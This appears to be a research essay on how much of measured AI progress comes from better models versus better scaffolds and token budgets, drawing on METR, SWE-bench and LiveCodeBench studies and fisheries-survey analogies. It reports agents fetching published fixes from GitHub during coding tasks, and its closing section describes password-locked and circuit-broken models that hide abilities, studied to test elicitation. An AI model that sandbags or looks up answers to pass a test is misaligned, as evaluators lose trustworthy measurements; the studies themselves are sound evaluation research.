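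In the logs, GPT-5.4 read values off a rendered figure in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs, against 1% in Codex CLI, which may help explain why it did so badly in CORE-Agent. The code's text output sometimes contained the answer. Reading a figure worked 93% of the time after the code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the code. Agents in CORE-Agent were also more likely to rewrite broken code from scratch, which succeeded 68% of the time across all scaffolds, compared with 95% for direct repairs.

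### Do Claude Code and Codex lengthen METR's time horizons?

METR usually measures time horizons in one of two scaffolds, and it hasn't optimised either for a particular family of models. One is a version of ReAct. The other, Triframe, generates several possible actions at each step, has copies of the model rate them, and carries out the highest-rated one.

In February 2026 METR tested whether commercial coding scaffolds would do better than those it had already used. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared their time horizons with its existing results for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. To allow for chance, it recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, about what we would expect if the two scaffolds were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests it may be worse, but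 neither difference was statistically significant.

METR checked whether the commercial scaffolds had run out of tokens. Opus 4.5 originally had 8 million tokens per attempt in both scaffolds, and its results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by that point. Raising the limit to 32 million barely changed the preliminary estimate of its time horizon.

METR's explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively and check the agent's work as it goes, whereas METR's tasks give the agent nobody to talk to. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, though there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code did not identify its solution as poor until the last step of its plan, and then submitted it without trying another approach.

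Critics argued that METR's chart understates what AI can do. They said that much of the practical improvement in AI coding during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR had used neither. They also called METR's software, Inspect, a proprietary harness that was almost certainly worse than either product. METR replied that it had tested both products, and the critics corrected their article.

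They were also wrong about Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework that AISI developed. METR (2026) moved its evaluations to Inspect from its own software. Inspect can run many different scaffolds, and METR used it to run Claude Code and Codex too.

METR's result may not hold for every model, because the test used GPT-5 and not GPT-5-Codex, which may be better suited to OpenAI's scaffold. The METR researcher who ran the test doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would matter to anyone measuring a trend. An earlier trial of Codex for METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max showed no major improvement, which makes a large effect less likely. The engineers' impression could still be right for interactive work, which METR did not test.

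### How much of the difference is chance?

Many scaffold comparisons are too small to distinguish a modest effect from luck. Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks for *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The 95% interval for MiniMax's 8-point gap between Goose and OpenCode ran from 0 to 18 points.

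Token use differed far more. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but took only about 1.2 times as many turns. Part of this gap may be an artefact, as Vats and Golev list differences in how the scaffolds count tokens as one likely cause. Goose's token count with Qwen averages roughly 750 per turn, which seems too low to include the conversation history that agents normally resend at every step.

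In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tried all four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The table shows how many of 15 retail tasks each model completed.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot (examples in the prompt) | 11 | 8 | 9 |
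| Act (actions only) | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct (reasoning before each action) | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o's score varied by four tasks, or 27 percentage points, depending on the scaffold. Adding examples to the prompt did not improve any model's score over plain tool calling. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the Sonnet test with tool calling and changed nothing, its score still rose from 11 to 13. None of the differences between a model's best and worst scaffolds was statistically significant, though ReAct came last for all three models.

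In a larger study, *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. They used two sets of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the 45 hardest and 445 others. They also repeated many runs unchanged and used these repeats as their main basis for comparison.

On the hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as repeating a run in the same scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. Many of the changes cancelled out, so pass rates changed by less.

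Four of the models also ran on the larger set, which gave twelve pairwise comparisons of scaffolds. In eight of them, Liu and Han ruled out a difference of more than 5 points, using 90% intervals. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points.

The exceptions depended on the model. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, over two runs, but its scores in those two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

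Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 on the hard tasks in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier, and it scored within one task of its result in the newer version. They cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that found no significant gain for a fixed model across 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, though token use nearly doubled. Both results suggest that recent updates have added little effort creep on coding tasks, but the first is weak evidence because a comparison on 45 tasks detects even a 13-point difference only about half the time.

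### What could reconcile these findings?

The studies partly disagree because they used different baselines. A scaffold effect looks large when one of the scaffolds is poor, just as a boat's relative fishing power looks high when the standard vessel is weak. METR's baselines were strong because it compared each commercial product with the better of its two scaffolds for that product's model. In preliminary measurements, that was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5.

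A scaffold can also score badly because the evaluator has not connected it properly to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

Scores also depend on budgets, including limits less visible than the total number of tokens. Qwen3.8-27B's poor results in OpenCode seem to come largely from a cap on the length of a single response. When a response reached the cap, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. On tasks where this had happened, raising the cap increased OpenCode's successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, an improvement just short of statistical significance. Gundlach and colleagues found some signs that certain scaffolds work better on small budgets and others on large ones, so two studies with different budgets could rank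 the same scaffolds differently and both be right.

Some scaffold effects depend on the model, and averaging over models can hide them. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking rules on 156 cases in each of five scaffolds. Averaged over models, compliance ranged from 87.3% to 92.1% across scaffolds. But one Qwen model was the most compliant model when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the bank's policy (82.1%). For another model, the scaffold made no detectable difference. The overall test for an interaction between model and scaffold fell just short of significance ($p = 0.07$).

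Fine-tuning can make a model's score depend more on the scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's runs lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the original models' scores varied far less.

The type of task probably explains much of what remains. In software repair, a capable model can do nearly everything from a command line or replace one tool with another. When Liu and Han removed either Claude Code's file-editing tools or its command line, Opus 5 came within one task of its usual results on the hard set. GAIA questions often depend on finding information, so a poor browser or search tool can prevent the model from reaching the answer.

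Access to information can also distort coding scores. When Liu and Han gave agents web access in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. A scaffold with web access would have looked much better at repairing software, even though the agent had only looked up the answer.

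## Can a time series separate better models from better elicitation?

Running one model in several scaffolds shows how much the scaffolds differ at one date. Estimating a trend also requires knowing how much elicitation improved between dates, which is harder to find out because new models usually arrive with new scaffolds.

Suppose better models multiply the time horizon, $h$, by one constant factor a year and better elicitation multiplies it by another. Let $t$ be the model's release date in years and $u$ the date of its scaffold. Then

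$$\ln h = c + g\,t + e\,u + \varepsilon$$

where $g$ is the growth that comes from models, $e$ the growth that comes from elicitation, and $c$ a constant. Now write $u = t + d$, so that $d$ is how much newer the scaffold is than the model:

$$\ln h = c + (g + e)\,t + e\,d + \varepsilon$$

The slope of the trend is $g + e$, and only variation in $d$ gives information about $e$ alone. If every model runs in a scaffold of the same age as the model, $d$ is always zero and the trend absorbs all elicitation growth, just as the year effect absorbs an improvement shared by a whole fleet.

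In practice $d$ varies too little to estimate elicitation's yearly factor precisely. Suppose 14 models have horizons that scatter by about 30% around the trend, and values of $d$ that are unrelated to release date. If those values have a standard deviation of one month, the 95% interval for the yearly factor runs from about a seventh of the estimate to seven times it. If the standard deviation is one year, the interval is about 17% either way. Evaluators can create that much variation by running old models in new scaffolds, but only while the old models are still available.

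### Where model and scaffold dates coincide

*CurveShift*, by Meng and colleagues, shows how closely the dates coincide in public data. It divides models at September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. In METR's data on tasks that take a person more than four hours, only one later model had run in a scaffold that earlier models also used, and it was not a reasoning model. The 134 SWE-bench Verified submissions in the study have the same problem.

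The study's main question is whether newer AI models have improved more on hard tasks than their overall ability would predict. At first sight, they have. The table shows the yearly change in success rate on METR's tasks, in percentage points, and a simple model's prediction for the later period.

| Human time for the task | Before September 2024 | After | After, as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2 |
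| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

The prediction comes from a Rasch model, which assigns each AI model one ability and each task one difficulty, and sets the log-odds of success equal to the difference between them. Under the Rasch model, a steady rise in ability produces the fastest gains on tasks with success rates near 50%. As ability rises, these become longer tasks. A steady rise in ability can therefore account for most of the apparent shift towards hard tasks.

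But on the longest tasks, success rose by 21 points a year instead of the predicted 13. METR's data cannot show whether the extra gain came from the models or from the newer scaffolds they ran in. On SWE-bench Verified, the extra gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

### A benchmark without a scaffold

To remove scaffolds from the comparison, Meng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The model reads each problem and writes a program, without tools or the chance to run the code and try again. The data cover 1,055 problems and 66 models, 14 of them from before September 2024. The problems are labeled by difficulty (322 easy, 383 medium and 350 hard), and the labels don't depend on how well AI models do.

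The first step is to estimate each model's ability, $\theta_m$, from the easy and medium problems only. Holding those estimates fixed, the researchers then fitted this equation to the hard problems:

$$\text{logit}(p_{mi}) = \alpha\,\theta_m + c_i + \delta\,\text{post}_m$$

Here $p_{mi}$ is model $m$'s chance of solving hard problem $i$, and $c_i$ accounts for the problem's difficulty. $\text{post}_m$ is 1 for models released from September 2024 onwards and 0 for earlier ones. The quantity of interest, $\delta$, is the extra gain on hard problems beyond what a model's easy and medium results would predict.

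The parameter $\alpha$, which sets how strongly success on hard problems depends on general ability, is hard to estimate separately from $\delta$. Newer models have more general ability, so a high $\alpha$ with a low $\delta$ fits the data about as well as a low $\alpha$ with a high $\delta$. When the researchers tried to estimate both, the sign of $\delta$ changed with the starting values they gave the software. So they fixed $\alpha$ at several values and reported $\delta$ for each, much as stock assessors run a model under several rates of creep.

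| Assumed $\alpha$ | Extra gain on hard problems, $\delta$ (logits) |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.35 |
| 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 |

Their own estimate of $\alpha$ is 0.83, but they use 1.00 for the headline because it gives the smallest gain of the three. A gain of 0.40 logits would raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%. It would disappear only if $\alpha$ were above about 1.22. (The figures include a small downward correction, which the researchers calculated by planting known effects in simulated data and seeing how well their method recovered them.)

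Resampling problems gives a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.67 logits for the headline estimate, and resampling models gives 0.09 to 0.60. Resampling whole families of models, such as all of OpenAI's, gives an interval that includes zero. There are only 11 families, and OpenAI's has a lot of influence. Without OpenAI's models, the uncorrected estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.15.

Differences in the number of attempts also complicate the estimate. Most of the older models tried each problem ten times, while most of the newer ones tried only once. The estimate gives more weight to results based on more attempts, and without that weighting it drops to about −0.05. But the unweighted method is unreliable here, since it returned −0.09 on average in simulations where the true effect was 0.45. Meng and colleagues also acknowledge that they tried many specifications before settling on the one used for this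 estimate.

### What the LiveCodeBench result can tell us about growth

The 0.40 logits measure only the extra improvement on hard problems, after the method has removed the general rise in ability, so they are not the share of AI progress that comes from better models. The raw success rates are more useful for separating capability from elicitation. Models from before September 2024 solved 3.8% of the hard problems per attempt, and later ones solved 27.6%. The odds of success rose nearly tenfold, and no scaffold contributed to the rise. But the earlier group includes some small models, one with only 1.3 billion parameters, so the comparison overstates progress among the best models.

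Removing the scaffold does not remove all differences in elicitation either. LiveCodeBench scores still include whatever reasoning models gain from their long chains of thought, much as effort per trip can still vary after a fisheries analysis removes the effect of the boats. Meng and colleagues describe their estimate as the performance of models as deployed, not the effect of the weights alone.

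They checked one simple explanation, that newer models do better only because they use more computing power. When they counted a problem as solved if any of an older model's ten attempts succeeded, the older models' success rate rose from 3.8% to only 7.0%, and the extra gain stayed positive. Repeated attempts would therefore not have closed the gap, but this check doesn't show what the older models could have done with longer reasoning, which they were not trained to use.

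The result also covers only one kind of task. Contest problems are short and fully specified, whereas much of the work in an agentic benchmark is finding information and recovering from mistakes over many steps. It isn't clear what running a model without a scaffold would mean on such tasks.

The researchers tried to repeat the analysis on mathematics contests from 2025. Each contest had results for 35 to 67 models, but at most two of those models dated from before September 2024. Developers have since withdrawn the leading closed models of that period, so nobody can now collect the missing results.

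### What happened when METR changed its software

METR's time-horizon series has the same problem with withdrawn models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) presented the original series, in which horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, with twice as many that take a person eight hours or more. At the same time, it moved the evaluations from Vivaria, METR's own software, to Inspect.

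METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the series. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some had been so far behind the best models at release that they were unlikely to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the scaffold that lets models call tools. Two of the 14, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, had run the new tasks only in Vivaria before being withdrawn. For the long trend back to 2019, METR joined the old estimates for the three earliest models to the new estimates for the rest.

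Even with these gaps, re-running old models in a new setup is close to what a fisheries scientist would want. The trend became steeper after the move, with the doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131 and the doubling time since 2024 falling from 109 to 89. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. If better software had produced much of the growth since 2023, the older models should have gained from the new setup and the trend should have become flatter.

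METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It compared five models on the original tasks in both frameworks to isolate the effect of the software.

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon in Inspect (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 1.05 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | 1.34 |
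| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 0.93 |

GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better in the old framework, which METR takes as evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. On the new tasks, three models run in both frameworks had almost the same horizons in each.

From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the measured horizon grew 31-fold with both models in Vivaria and 45-fold with both in Inspect. It grew 29-fold with GPT-4o in Vivaria and Opus 4.5 in Inspect, as in a series that changed software partway through. The switch would therefore have made growth look slightly smaller. However, the individual horizons are imprecise, and Opus 4.5's interval in Inspect runs from 106 to 1,258 minutes.

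The comparison is a weaker test of elicitation growth than it appears. METR built Vivaria in 2023 but still used it for Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, so the scaffold was not frozen in 2023. METR also did not adopt Inspect to elicit more capability from the models.

There may also be a pair effect, with new scaffolds suiting new models and old scaffolds suiting old ones. Running every model in the newest scaffold could then make the old models look worse than they were and growth look too fast. In the five-model comparison, using Inspect instead of Vivaria for both GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 raises the number of doublings between them from 5.0 to 5.5. The difference is modest, but GPT-4o already used tools much as current models do. The choice of scaffold could matter far more for GPT-3, which did not.

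### The rate reported in November 2026

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The tasks had changed again, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks much longer than those in the original set. So comparing the 3.6 months with January's 89 days doesn't show that progress had slowed.

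The new tasks were needed because the old ones had become too easy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or 13 months of progress at the November rate. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the interval suggests. In a reply to the critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, METR explained that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. All the models share those tasks, so the differences between them are generally significant.

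Under the procedure METR described earlier in 2026, evaluators choose a scaffold for each model and check after the runs whether the token limit was high enough. This guards against badly underestimating any one model, but it lets the scaffold and token limit change from one model to the next. Any gains from those changes would be included in the measured growth.

### A sensitivity table

Tuna scientists deal with an unknown rate of creep by running the assessment under several assumed rates, and the same can be done here. If the horizon doubles every $T$ months and elicitation alone multiplies it by $r$ a year, the underlying doubling time is

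$$T_{\text{underlying}} = \frac{12 \ln 2}{\ln\left(2^{12/T} / r\right)}$$

The table applies this to $T = 3.6$. Nobody has measured the values in the first column, so they are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow another 100-fold if elicitation stopped improving and the models kept improving at their underlying rate.

| Assumed yearly factor from elicitation | Yearly growth from models | Underlying doubling time | Time to grow 100-fold without further elicitation gains |
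|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (elicitation gets worse) | 12.6-fold | 3.3 months | 22 months |
| 1 (no change) | 10.1-fold | 3.6 months | 24 months |
| 1.2 | 8.4-fold | 3.9 months | 26 months |
| 1.5 | 6.7-fold | 4.4 months | 29 months |
| 2 | 5.0-fold | 5.1 months | 34 months |
| 3 | 3.4-fold | 6.9 months | 46 months |

In a fishery, creep of 3% a year can mean that a flat index hides a collapsing stock. Growth in the AI horizon is much larger, so even if elicitation doubled the horizon every year, the models would still be improving about fivefold. The assumed contribution from elicitation matters more for forecasts, since the same growth takes two years in the second row and nearly four in the bottom row.

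Better elicitation can explain away the acceleration in progress only if elicitation itself started improving much faster. If it had contributed nothing before and then grew about threefold a year, it could account for the whole speed-up, because the underlying doubling time would now be 6.9 months, close to the original seven. If elicitation had instead multiplied horizons by 1.5 a year throughout, the underlying doubling time would have fallen from 10.6 months to 4.4, which is a sharper acceleration than the one in the raw figures.

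The speed-up may have other causes. Epoch AI points out that it found faster progress on measures covering areas where a computer can check the answers, which suits those areas to reinforcement learning. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, also put growth at about tenfold a year. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. By either account, much of the speed-up would come from training, which counts as capability here.

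The table treats each doubling as the same amount of progress, although Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. The leading models passed through that range before 2025, so this would have made the earlier trend look too fast, but it can't explain the recent pace. ErnestScribbler warns that if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and the error would grow as models improved. He could not test this without more data from METR.

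### Which rows does the evidence support?

For METR's own series, the evidence favours the rows near the top. Claude Code and Codex did not clearly lengthen the horizons of the two models METR tried in them, and *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) mentions earlier tests on other models with similar results. Moving to Inspect did not consistently lengthen horizons either. If METR's scaffolds had been improving threefold a year, so little difference between the ones it compared would be surprising.

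But these tests compare scaffolds that METR was using, or could have used, at about the same time. Estimating a yearly rate requires running the same model in a scaffold from 2023 and one from 2026, and none of the tests does this. The closest is Liu and Han's test, which ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old version of Claude Code and found that its score hardly changed.

Liu and Han's test would probably have detected a doubling of the horizon, at least for a model near 50% success, but would usually have missed a 1.5-fold increase. With 45 tasks, they could detect a 13-point difference about half the time. If the odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long, doubling the horizon raises a 50% success rate to 67%, and multiplying it by 1.5 raises it to 60%. One model and one scaffold can't establish the rate for the field, but the result counts against the bottom two rows for recent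 scaffold updates in coding.

Token budgets are harder to rule out. AISI's higher token limit lengthened the frontier horizon about sevenfold on its cybersecurity tasks. If an evaluator had phased in the higher limit over two years, it would have multiplied horizons by about 2.6 a year, a rate between those in the last two rows. METR's check of Opus 4.5 found almost no gain from quadrupling the budget, so token budgets seem unlikely to have produced a fast rate in METR's data up to that point. But the check covered only one model in late 2025, and later models can make use of more tokens.

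At the other extreme, elicitation cannot plausibly account for all the growth. It would have to multiply horizons tenfold a year, and differences in how METR set up each model would have to explain the 45-fold gap between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 on the same tasks in the same framework. The rise on LiveCodeBench, which uses no scaffold, makes this even less plausible.

A factor between 1 and 1.5 a year seems most likely for METR's series, which gives an underlying doubling time of roughly 3.6 to 4.4 months. This range is a judgement based on scattered tests, about as well supported as the creep rates that tuna scientists borrow for fleets without a survey. The range should be wider for a leaderboard that accepts whatever scaffold and budget each developer submits.

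### When newer models are the ones held back

Newer models can also receive worse elicitation than older ones, which would reverse the bias discussed so far. An evaluator may have spent months adapting a scaffold to older models but have only a week or two with a new one. Evaluators may also take time to learn how a new model works best, as the Australian prawn fishers did with their plotters.

Like a constant catchability, this delay does not bias the slope if it is the same for every model. But if evaluators have improved their results for older models and have only a first attempt for the latest, the end of the line bends downwards. A reader may then see a slowdown that reflects only how recently the last few models came out.

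A fixed token limit can have a similar effect because, as AISI found, newer models do more with extra tokens. Keeping a low limit for every model avoids creep, but that limit suits older models better. Someone who wants to know what the newest models can do would underestimate how fast their capabilities are growing.

The first row of the sensitivity table represents this case. If the newest models fall further short of their potential each year, so that elicitation multiplies horizons by 0.8 annually, the underlying doubling time is 3.3 months instead of 3.6. Stock assessors rarely need such a row, since fleets seldom get worse at fishing for long. AI evaluations should include it, because testers have to keep up with models that change every few months.

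## What measurements would separate the two better?

Estimates of how fast elicitation improves depend on a few scattered comparisons, because the existing benchmark data were not designed to separate models from scaffolds. Fisheries scientists get firmer answers by planning measurements in advance, with surveys, vessel calibrations and gear trials, and AI evaluators could do the same.

### A fixed reference scaffold

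A reference scaffold is the counterpart of a research survey. Evaluators run every new model in one version of the software, with the same prompts, tools and token limit. This keeps scaffold improvements from contributing to the trend.

Simple scaffolds, such as mini-SWE-agent and Terminus 2 (from the makers of the benchmark Terminal-Bench), are good candidates because they have few parts that could favour one developer's models. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) notes that two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and GSO, already run every model in one fixed scaffold. It puts the average cost of running an agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so one extra run per model is affordable. Long tasks with large token budgets would cost more.

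A reference series would by design exclude any gains from products such as Claude Code. METR's critics complained that its chart missed such gains. Evaluators can report results with the best available scaffold separately.

A more serious problem is that the scaffold may suit some generations of models better than others. METR originally developed Triframe for o1-preview, and the researcher who compared it with Codex thinks it mostly suits reasoning models. A series run entirely in Triframe might therefore exaggerate the progress that came with reasoning models. A series could also understate progress if newer models fit the old scaffold less well. For example, if models improve fivefold a year but the worsening fit lowers their measured performance by a further 20% each year, the series will show only fourfold growth.

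The models need fixed versions too. Of the 129 models in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how people judge chatbots, 33 were dated versions from developers, 73 had fixed published weights, and 23 were listed under names that could later refer to a different model. Even with a dated version, the provider can change the system prompt or the limit on answer length. Evaluators could check for such changes by re-running an old model in the reference scaffold every few months, since its score should stay about the same if nothing has changed.

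### Replacing the reference scaffold

A reference scaffold will eventually become unsuitable for new models, just as a survey ship must eventually be replaced. Survey scientists run the old and new ships side by side before retiring the old one.

In 2009 the *Henry B. Bigelow* replaced the *Albatross IV* in a trawl survey off the northeastern United States that had run for nearly half a century. The net, towing speed and length of each tow changed as well. To make catches from the old and new series comparable, both ships towed at 636 stations in 2008. The tows at each station were close enough in place and time to sample similar densities of fish, but far enough apart that one would not disturb the other.

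Miller, Das and colleagues (2010), in *Estimation of Albatross IV to Henry B. Bigelow Calibration Factors*, used these pairs to estimate the ratio of the two ships' catchabilities:

$$\rho = \frac{q_B}{q_A} = \frac{q_B D}{q_A D}$$

The simplest estimate of $\rho$ is the *Bigelow*'s total catch of a species divided by the *Albatross*'s. Dividing later *Bigelow* catches by $\rho$ converts them to the old ship's scale. According to the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), the new ship and gear are generally 2 to 10 times more efficient. Without the calibration, fish numbers would have seemed to jump in 2009.

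No single ratio worked in every case, because the ratio differed between species and, for some species, also varied with the season or the size of the fish. Miller and colleagues warn that a constant ratio may become unreliable if the mix of sizes in the stock changes.

The ships caught more than 300 species or species groups, but many were too rare to calibrate. Sand tiger sharks, for example, appeared at only two stations, and only in the *Albatross*'s net. The *Independent Panel Review of the NMFS Vessel Calibration Analyses* (2009) advised against converting a species' catches unless both ships had caught it at 30 or more stations. Only 47 species met that standard.

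An evaluator could calibrate scaffolds in a similar way by running several models in both the old and the new one. With $p$ for a model's score, the calibration factor is the average over those models of

$$\lambda = \text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) - \text{logit}(p_{\text{old}})$$

Subtracting $\lambda$ from the logits of later scores puts them on the old scale. The overlap should include weak and strong models, because the new scaffold's advantage may depend on capability, much as the *Bigelow*'s depended on the size of the fish. It also needs tasks of suitable difficulty, because a task that every model fails in both scaffolds gives no information about $\lambda$, just as a station where neither ship caught a species gave none about that species' ratio.

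Five overlap models would need five extra runs, costing $1,750 to $2,500 on SWE-bench Verified at Ge and colleagues' prices. If switching scaffolds changes the outcome of 13% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's median comparison, 500 tasks would be enough to measure one model's score difference between scaffolds to within about 3 percentage points.

METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect included an overlap of this kind, and the measured horizon rose for some models and fell for others. In a task-by-task comparison, Vivaria gave the higher average score on 51 tasks and Inspect on 31, but the difference was statistically significant on only three. There was no sign of a large gain that a single correction factor could remove.

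Evaluators also have to repeat the calibration when a scaffold changes but keeps its name. Scientists compared the survey's substitute ship, the *Delaware II*, with the *Albatross* between 1981 and 1991. They repeated the comparisons after the *Delaware II* was completely refitted in 1997 and found that for many species the difference between the ships had shrunk or reversed. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) gives a similar example from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Three submissions from different dates used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold of the same name, and they solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks.

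### Old and new models in old and new scaffolds

The Norwegian lobster researchers measured trap improvements by fishing with old and new traps in the same waters. Evaluators can also run old models, which is like being able to fish a past stock again. The table gives a schedule for three generations of models and scaffolds, with invented time horizons to illustrate what evaluators could learn from the results.

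| | Year 1 scaffold | Year 2 scaffold | Year 3 scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 model | 1 hour (run in year 1) | 1.2 hours (run in year 2) | 1.5 hours (run in year 3) |
| Year 2 model | 4 hours (run in year 2) | 6 hours (run in year 2) | 8 hours (run in year 3) |
| Year 3 model | 12 hours (run in year 3) | 24 hours (run in year 3) | 36 hours (run in year 3) |

An evaluator who ran each model only in the scaffold from its own year would measure horizons of 1, 6 and 36 hours. The evaluator could not tell how much of this 36-fold growth came from better models and how much from better scaffolds.

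The full table gives two ways to divide the 36-fold gain between models and elicitation. In the oldest scaffold, the models improved 12-fold, and moving the newest model to the newest scaffold added a factor of 3. Alternatively, moving the oldest model to the newest scaffold added only a factor of 1.5, and the models improved 24-fold in that scaffold. Over the two years, elicitation therefore contributed between 1.2-fold and 1.7-fold a year, and models between 3.5-fold and 4.9-fold.

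The two answers differ by a factor of 2 because the new scaffolds help new models more than old ones. This effect depends on the combination of model and scaffold, so no amount of extra data would assign it to either alone. Testing on the schedule does measure the effect's size, which testing with a single reference scaffold cannot do.

The schedule requires one run in the first year, three in the second and five in the third. All nine would cost $3,150 to $4,500 on SWE-bench Verified, or up to $13,500 if each were done three times. Evaluators could hold the number of new runs to three a year by pairing only neighbouring generations, but error would then accumulate in comparisons across many years.

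Testing several token limits doesn't require separate runs for each limit. METR calculated scores at many token budgets from the same runs by counting a run as a failure at any budget smaller than the number of tokens it needed to finish. These scores are only approximate, because an agent that knows it has fewer tokens may work differently.

Public data are a poor substitute for such a schedule. Even if an analyst keeps only the part of the SWE-bench Verified data in which every model was tested with at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models, only 20 of the 70 possible model-scaffold pairs have scores.

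The main difficulty is making each combination work properly. An old model may fail in a new scaffold simply because it gets the tool-call format wrong. If evaluators fix such problems for some combinations and not others, their effort becomes another source of creep.

### Keeping the old models

The schedule also requires the first model to still be available in the third year. Developers often withdraw closed models, which is one reason METR could not re-estimate its whole series.

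A fishery survey on Lake Huron lost a comparison this way when both its nets and its vessels changed over the years. Scientists could correct only for the nets, because one vessel had made tows with both. According to a report from the Great Lakes Fishery Commission, there were no known data for comparing the vessels.

Archived open-weight models are valuable because no developer can withdraw a copy that an evaluator already holds. The evaluator can run that copy in scaffolds built later, with settings that no provider can change. The archive also has to include the old scaffolds and the tasks' software environments so that the evaluator can compare new scaffolds with old ones.

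Results from open-weight models may not carry over to closed ones, particularly those trained in their developers' own scaffolds. Evaluators should also run closed models in both old and new scaffolds while the models are still available. Developers could help by giving evaluators access to old versions after withdrawing them from sale.

### Models with a hidden ability

Fisheries scientists test standardisation on simulated stocks because they know the true trend in those stocks. AI researchers can create a similar test by hiding an ability in a model. They know how well the model performs when the ability isn't hidden, so they can measure how much of that performance each elicitation method recovers.

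The usual approach is a password-locked model, which researchers train to answer correctly when the prompt contains a password and incorrectly when it doesn't. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also describes the circuit-broken model, a version that should be harder to unlock. Further training makes its internal representations, as well as its answers, differ when the password is absent.

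*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared methods on both kinds of model. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a code-generation task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability. Combining methods seemed to help, and the study recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it.

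Fine-tuning may need little data. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a small number of high-quality demonstrations was often enough, even when they came from a narrow range of tasks. When evaluators could judge answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

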